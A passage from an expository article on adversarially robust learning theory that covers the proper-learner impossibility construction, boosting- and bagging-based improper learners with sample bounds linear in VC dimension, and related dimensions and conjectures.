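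Proving the conjecture would require structures of this kind with arbitrarily many positions while dim_U stays bounded. There is a precedent in multiclass learning, where there are more than two labels. Brukhim and others proved in 2022 that the Natarajan dimension, which is also defined using complete cubes, does not determine which multiclass problems are learnable.

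## Learning when the VC dimension is finite and the adversarial one is not

The grid class of Cullina and colleagues has VC dimension 1 and an AVC of at least p, yet it can be learned without data by always outputting the constant predictor -1. Every predictor in the class is robustly wrong on all positive examples. The constant predictor is also wrong on those, but it is right on every negative example, so it does at least as well as any predictor in the class under every distribution D.

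This learner is improper because the constant predictor is not in the class. A proper learner can also solve the grid problem without data, so a large gap between d and AVC does not by itself make a class hard to learn, even with a proper learner. But in 2019, Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with d = 1 on which every proper learner fails.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

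The construction starts from the hidden-point class on 3m inputs x_1, ..., x_3m. This class has a predictor h_v for each string v of 3m bits. The predictor outputs -1 at one private point in the ball around each x_i with v_i = 1, and +1 everywhere else, so its robust loss on (x_i, +1) is v_i.

The robust loss class shatters all 3m pairs, but this alone does not make learning hard. The string 00...0 gives the constant predictor +1, which is robustly right on every positive example. Every predictor in the class is robustly wrong on negative examples, because it outputs -1 at only finitely many points and a ball contains infinitely many. A proper learner can therefore output the constant predictor +1 without looking at the data. Whenever a loss class shatters a set of pairs, some hypothesis has loss 0 on all of them, because that is one of the required patterns.

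Lemma 3 of the 2019 paper removes this hypothesis by keeping only the strings with exactly m ones. Each remaining predictor is robustly right on 2m of the 3m pairs and robustly wrong on the other m. The robust loss class still shatters any m of the pairs. Removing predictors cannot raise d, so d is still at most 1.

Now let D be uniform on 2m of the 3m pairs. The predictor that errs on exactly the m pairs left out has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. The learner is given the class and m examples, but not the 2m pairs on which D is supported.

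Any predictor the learner outputs has m robust errors among the 3m pairs, and only those in D add to its robust risk. Suppose we choose the 2m pairs in D at random and the sample contains s different pairs, where s is at most m. Of the 3m - s unseen pairs, 2m - s belong to D, and the sample gives no information about which ones. An error on an unseen pair therefore falls in D with probability (2m - s)/(3m - s), which is at least 1/2. An error on a sampled pair always falls in D. On average, at least m/2 of the errors fall in D, and each pair in D has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

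For some fixed choice of the 2m pairs, the expected risk must also be at least 1/4. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of at least 1/4 exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So for every proper learner with m examples, there is a realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. (No predictor in the class has robust risk above 1/2 on these distributions, so the same calculation in fact gives 1/3 instead of 1/7.)

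For m = 2 there are six inputs, and D is uniform on four of them, all with label +1. Suppose the sample contains x_1 and x_2, and the learner chooses the predictor that errs on x_3 and x_4. The other two inputs in D are equally likely to be any of the six pairs from x_3, ..., x_6. One pair contains neither x_3 nor x_4, and the robust risk is then 0. Four pairs contain exactly one of them, which gives a risk of 1/4, and one pair contains both, which gives a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 1/4, and no other choice of predictor gives a lower average.

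With many more than m examples, the learner would see nearly all of the 2m pairs and could avoid them, so Lemma 3 needs a different class for each m. Montasser and colleagues build a single class that the learner fails on at every sample size by putting the class for each m in its own region of space and taking the union. They also make each predictor output -1 at the centres x_i of all the other regions. Otherwise, a predictor from one region would output +1 throughout every other region and be robustly correct there. This change gives any predictor from the wrong region a robust risk of 1, and Lemma 3 covers the predictors from the right region.

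The union still has VC dimension 1. A centre gets +1 only from the predictors of its own region, and a private point gets -1 only from its owner. Checking pairs of points then shows that one pattern is always missing:

- Two centres in the same region always get the same label, and two centres in different regions never both get +1.
- Two private points with the same owner always get the same label, and two with different owners never both get -1.
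- A centre and a private point never both get -1 if the owner belongs to the centre's region. If it belongs to another region, the centre never gets +1 while the private point gets -1.

No proper learner can robustly learn this class from any amount of data. This includes adversarial training with a smooth loss, as long as the trained model belongs to H. But an improper learner needs no data, for the same reason as on the grid: it can always output the constant predictor +1, which does at least as well as any predictor in H. Every predictor in H outputs -1 at only countably many points, so every negative example has a perturbation that it gets wrong, and the constant predictor is right on every positive example.

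The construction also gives a lower bound for finite perturbation sets. The ball around x_i needs one private point for each string with v_i = 1, which makes C(3m - 1, m - 1) points. If the perturbation sets contain only the centres and these private points, then for m = 10, k is about ten million and ten examples are too few for any proper learner. In general, log₂ k is below 3m, so proper learning can require more than (log₂ k)/3 examples even when d = 1. The general upper bound for RERM is of order d log k, so when d = 1 no proper learner can improve the dependence on k by more than a constant factor.

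### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets are. In the realizable setting, their learner needs on the order of

(d d* log(d d*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where d* is the dual VC dimension. It works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every group of n training examples, where n is a constant times d. This gives a list of at most (em/n)^n predictors.
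2. Collect all perturbations of all training examples, each with the label of its example. Keep only one of any group of perturbations that have the same label and that no predictor in the list tells apart. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma with inputs and hypotheses swapped, finitely many remain.
3. Apply boosting, a method that repeatedly picks a predictor from the list and then gives more weight to the perturbations it got wrong. Continue until at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right at every perturbation.
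4. Draw a number of the chosen predictors of order d*, such that the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at every point. Output their majority vote, which is still right at every perturbation of every training example.

Boosting requires that, for any weighting of the perturbations, some predictor in the list has a weighted error below 1/3. To find one, we draw n perturbations according to the weights, where n is large enough for ordinary learning to reach an error below 1/3. We then run RERM on the training examples that these perturbations came from. RERM gets every perturbation of its training examples right, so it gets all n right.

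The final vote depends only on the s training examples used in the chosen runs of RERM, and s is of order d d*. The other m - s examples act as a test set. If a particular choice of s examples leads to a predictor with robust risk above ε, it makes no robust error on the remaining examples with probability at most (1 - ε)^(m-s). There are at most m^s ways to choose the s examples in order, so with probability at least 1 - δ the robust risk of the vote is at most

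(s ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m - s).

The argument does not involve AVC, but its bound has an extra factor of d*. For halfspaces, d* is of the same order as d, so the bound grows roughly like d². In the worst case, d* is 2^(d+1) - 1, so for d = 10, d* is 2,047 and d d* is 20,470. The learner is also impractical, since it runs RERM about m^d times, or 10^30 times for m = 1,000 and d = 10.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues first use RERM to find the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis in H gets entirely right. They then boost the realizable learner on that part, which gives a bound of order d d*/ε² times logarithmic factors. They left open whether the exponential dependence on d could become linear, and suggested trying other improper methods such as bagging. Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random versions of the sample and combines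 the results by a vote.

### Two bounds that are linear in d

Seven years later, bagging gave the answer. In August 2026, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a bagged version of RERM needs only on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples in the realizable setting, for every perturbation map U. Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the same bound in September, using a different form of bagging. They also reached the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. The main terms compare as follows:

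| Learner | Realizable | Agnostic | Runs of RERM (realizable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 2019 | d d*/ε, times a logarithm | d d*/ε², times logarithms | about m^d |
| Bootstrap bagging, August 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², times squared logarithm | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging, September 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² | 2^m, or about m(d* + log(m/δ)) with random subsets |

The new bounds also improve on results for special cases. Unlike the bound of Ashtiani and colleagues, the realizable bound for bagging does not grow with the input dimension p and does not compare the learner to hypotheses at a larger radius. However, the learner of Ashtiani and colleagues runs RERM only once.

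Hanneke and Shaeiri disclose that they developed their main technical ideas iteratively with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Their proof for the realizable setting is short enough to check by hand.

### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

For a sample of m examples and a subset A of their indices, let h_A be the output of RERM on the examples indexed by A. The learner computes h_A for all 2^m subsets and outputs the majority vote of these predictors. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, training on the examples kept, and taking the majority vote over all outcomes of the tosses. The number of examples kept has a binomial distribution, hence the name *binomial bagging*. RERM may break ties in any fixed way that does not depend on the order of the examples.

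To estimate the robust risk, remove one example from the sample, form the vote from the rest, and test it on the example removed. Let q be the number of examples for which this test finds a robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that

q ≤ 60d

for every sample on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust error. The bound does not depend on m or on U.

For each of the q errors, the proof fixes one *witness*, a point z_i in U(x_i) that the vote without example i mislabels. It then counts subsets in two ways.

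The first count shows that many subsets lead to many errors. Half of the 2^m subsets leave out example i, and these are exactly the subsets that take part in the vote without example i. Since that vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of their predictors are wrong there. So h_A is wrong at z_i for at least a quarter of all subsets A. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. Let g be the fraction of subsets for which h_A is wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. None of the predictors is wrong at more than q witnesses, so

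q/4 ≤ gq + (1 - g)q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

The second count shows that no single pattern of errors can occur very often. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the hypotheses in H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on the q witnesses, when q ≥ d ≥ 1. At least 2^m/16 subsets lead to patterns with q/5 errors or more. One such pattern must therefore come from at least

2^m / (16(eq/d)^d)

different subsets. But whenever h_A is wrong at z_i, the subset A cannot contain example i, because RERM gets every perturbation of its training examples right. So all the subsets behind this pattern leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m-q/5) subsets of this kind. Comparing the two numbers gives

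2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left-hand side grows exponentially in q, while the right-hand side grows only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left-hand side is 4,096 and the right is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q/d and for every larger d, which proves the bound. As d grows, the constant obtained from the same inequality falls from 60 to about 32.

A new example is related to a training sample in the same way that the removed example is related to the rest of its sample, so the vote trained on m - 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/m. When d = 1, 1,200 examples are enough to bring this risk to at most 5%, even for the class that no proper learner can learn.

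### Why AVC does not appear

The proof applies the Sauer–Shelah lemma to H itself, at the q witnesses. These points can stay fixed as the hypothesis varies because the proof only has to account for the errors of m particular predictors, the leave-one-out votes. A uniform convergence argument would have to cover every hypothesis in H, each with its own worst perturbation.

The vote is essential because the adversary can make it err only with a single perturbation at which at least half of the predictors are wrong. One h_A makes a robust error if it is wrong anywhere in U(x_i), and different h_A may be wrong at different points. In the class of Lemma 3, each predictor labels some points -1 that no other predictor does, so the vote can be wrong at one of these points only if RERM returns the same predictor for at least half of the subsets.

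*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* uses the same idea in a different form. For an example (x, y) and a point z in U(x), some fraction of the predictors that RERM produces from random training samples are wrong at z. The largest such fraction over z in U(x) is small on average over examples. If the worst z is instead chosen separately for each predictor, the average is the expected robust risk of a single run of RERM, which need not go to zero.

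To prove the first claim, Montasser picks, for each x, a perturbation at which the fraction of wrong predictors is close to its maximum. This choice depends on D but not on any individual predictor, so the problem becomes ordinary learning at the chosen points, where the relevant VC dimension is at most d. A known result for ordinary learning bounds the average square of the fraction by a constant times d/m. By Markov's inequality, for any fixed level, the share of examples where the fraction exceeds that level is at most a constant times d/m.

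His learner draws each training set with replacement, as bagging usually does. When it draws m - 1 times from m examples, it misses any given example with probability at least 1/e. This probability has the same role as the coin toss in binomial bagging and leads to a leave-one-out bound of order d.

### High probability and fewer runs of RERM

To turn a bound on the expected risk into one that holds with probability at least 1 - δ, both papers use a technique that Aden-Ali and others introduced in 2023. For each t from about m/4 to m - 1, the learner forms a vote from the first t examples. With high probability, the average robust risk of these votes is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. Hanneke and Shaeiri then take a majority of the votes. If the majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong there, so the majority's robust risk is at most twice the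 average robust risk of the votes.

Computing all 2^m predictors is impossible for realistic m, but a random selection of them is enough. The selection must approximate the share of votes at every input at once, since the adversary may choose any input. The dual VC dimension measures how hard this is, so the number of runs in both papers grows with d*. The runs can take place in parallel because none uses another's results, whereas each round of boosting needs the result of the previous one.

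The proofs assume that RERM is exact. The second count would fail for a model that makes robust errors on its own training examples, as adversarially trained networks often do. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether combining such networks by a similar vote would reduce robust overfitting, but they report no experiments.

### The agnostic setting

When no hypothesis has zero robust risk, RERM makes errors even on the examples it keeps, so the argument must use a different comparison. Let r* be the smallest number of robust errors that any hypothesis in H makes on the sample. For each example i, let z_i be the perturbation on which the largest fraction of the predictors trained without i are wrong, and let p_i be that fraction.

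On the examples kept, h_A makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the whole sample, and that hypothesis makes r*/2 errors there on average. On the examples left out, h_A is wrong at (p_1 + ... + p_m)/2 of the points z_i on average. The difference between the errors left out and the errors kept is a sum with random signs, like the one in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Because the z_i are fixed, its expectation is at most a constant times √(dm). Therefore

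(p_1 + ... + p_m)/m ≤ r*/m + C√(d/m).

A majority vote would not preserve this bound, because it can double the error. If every p_i were 1/2, the vote could be wrong on every example, although the average of the p_i is only 1/2. Doubling the error does no harm when the best risk is zero, but it is too much when the learner has to come within ε of a positive best risk.

Hanneke and Shaeiri instead output +1 where the share of positive votes reaches a threshold, and choose the threshold that makes the fewest robust errors on a held-out third of the sample. If we pick a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an example whose worst fraction is p_i is robustly wrong with probability p_i. The expected robust error rate is therefore the average of the p_i, and some threshold does at least as well. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so the held-out examples are enough to find a good one.

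A more careful version of the argument gives their main theorem. If R is the lowest robust risk in H, then with probability at least 1 - δ the excess robust risk of the learner is at most a constant times

√(R(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For R = 0 this is the realizable bound, and for large R it is the usual agnostic one. For intermediate R, it can be much smaller than the agnostic bound. For example, if (d + log(1/δ))/m is 0.0001 and R is 0.01, the expression is 0.0011, whereas the agnostic bound, which does not use R, is 0.01. Montasser's agnostic result relies on the 2019 reduction to the realizable setting, which adds the squared logarithm in the table.

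Hanneke and Shaeiri also show when a proper learner can achieve a similar rate. Suppose there is a number K such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/K of them dissent. The smallest such K, which must be at least 2, is the *projection number* of H. Replacing the vote with that member of H gives a proper learner that needs on the order of (Kd log K + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. The projection number is infinite for the class on which proper learners fail. When all predictors from one region vote, the majority is +1 at every centre and private point there, with at most one dissenter at each point, but no member of H is +1 at all of these points.

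### A lower bound on the number of runs

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERM predictors is enough for the optimal rate. Montasser proves that no similar result holds under an adversary. For every d and m, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) - 1 on which any learner that has m examples and runs RERM at most d* - 1 times can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the predictors. For d = 10, a learner needs at least 2,047 runs to avoid this.

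The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows how this works. Suppose the learner has run RERM twice and obtained two predictors, neither of which is the target, meaning the hypothesis with zero robust risk. The class contains two inputs with these labels:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| First predictor | -1 | -1 |
| Second predictor | +1 | +1 |
| Every other hypothesis, including the target | +1 | -1 |

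A and B have different correct labels, but each of the learner's two predictors gives them the same label, so no combination of the two can distinguish A from B. The adversary presents A when the true label is +1 and B when it is -1, so the learner is wrong about half the time. A third predictor, which labels A +1 and B -1, would break the tie correctly at both inputs. For larger d, the class contains a pair like this for every set of up to d* - 1 predictors, where half of the set outputs -1 at both inputs and the other half outputs +1.

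The construction must also hide the target from the learner. Each training example rules out almost all wrong hypotheses, but the class is so large that many remain after m examples. RERM may return any of the remaining hypotheses and is unlikely to return the target in so few runs. The class also contains many copies of the inputs in a random order, so the learner cannot identify A and B from their positions.

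The lower bound applies to learners that can access H only through RERM. A learner with a complete description of H could simulate RERM any number of times. The class also grows with m, so the theorem does not give a single class on which too few runs fail for every sample size. Still, it shows that extra data cannot, in general, compensate for too few runs, and that the number of runs in the bagging algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor for fixed δ.

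### The exact dimension of 2022

Bounds in terms of d can be far too high for a particular perturbation map, such as one where U(x) is the whole domain. In 2022, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proposed a dimension that depends on both H and U and is finite exactly when robust learning is possible.

They derived it from an extension of the *one-inclusion graph*, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used for ordinary learning in 1994. The original graph has one vertex for each labeling that H produces on n given points, and an edge between any two labelings that differ at exactly one point. A learner that has seen every label except the one at that point must choose between the two labelings, and we can draw its choice as an arrow along the edge toward the labeling it picks. The number of arrows pointing away from the true labeling is the number of leave-one-out errors.

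Thresholds on a line can label three points as ---, --+, -++ or +++, and these labelings form a path with three edges. If every edge is directed towards +++, at most one edge leaves each vertex, so the learner makes at most one leave-one-out error. For any class of VC dimension d, one can direct the edges so that at most d leave each vertex.

The 2022 extension accounts for the perturbation sets and yields an optimal learner for each pair of H and U. The three researchers conjectured that the new dimension is at most of order d for every U. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* derives this conjecture from its leave-one-out bound, which holds for every sample that some hypothesis gets robustly right. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of 60d has the same form and also implies the conjecture, although their paper mentions it only as background.

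Whether this dimension is finite determines whether a class is learnable, but the exact number of examples needed for a given H and U is still unknown. Another conjecture from the 2022 paper is that a further dimension determines this number, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as open.
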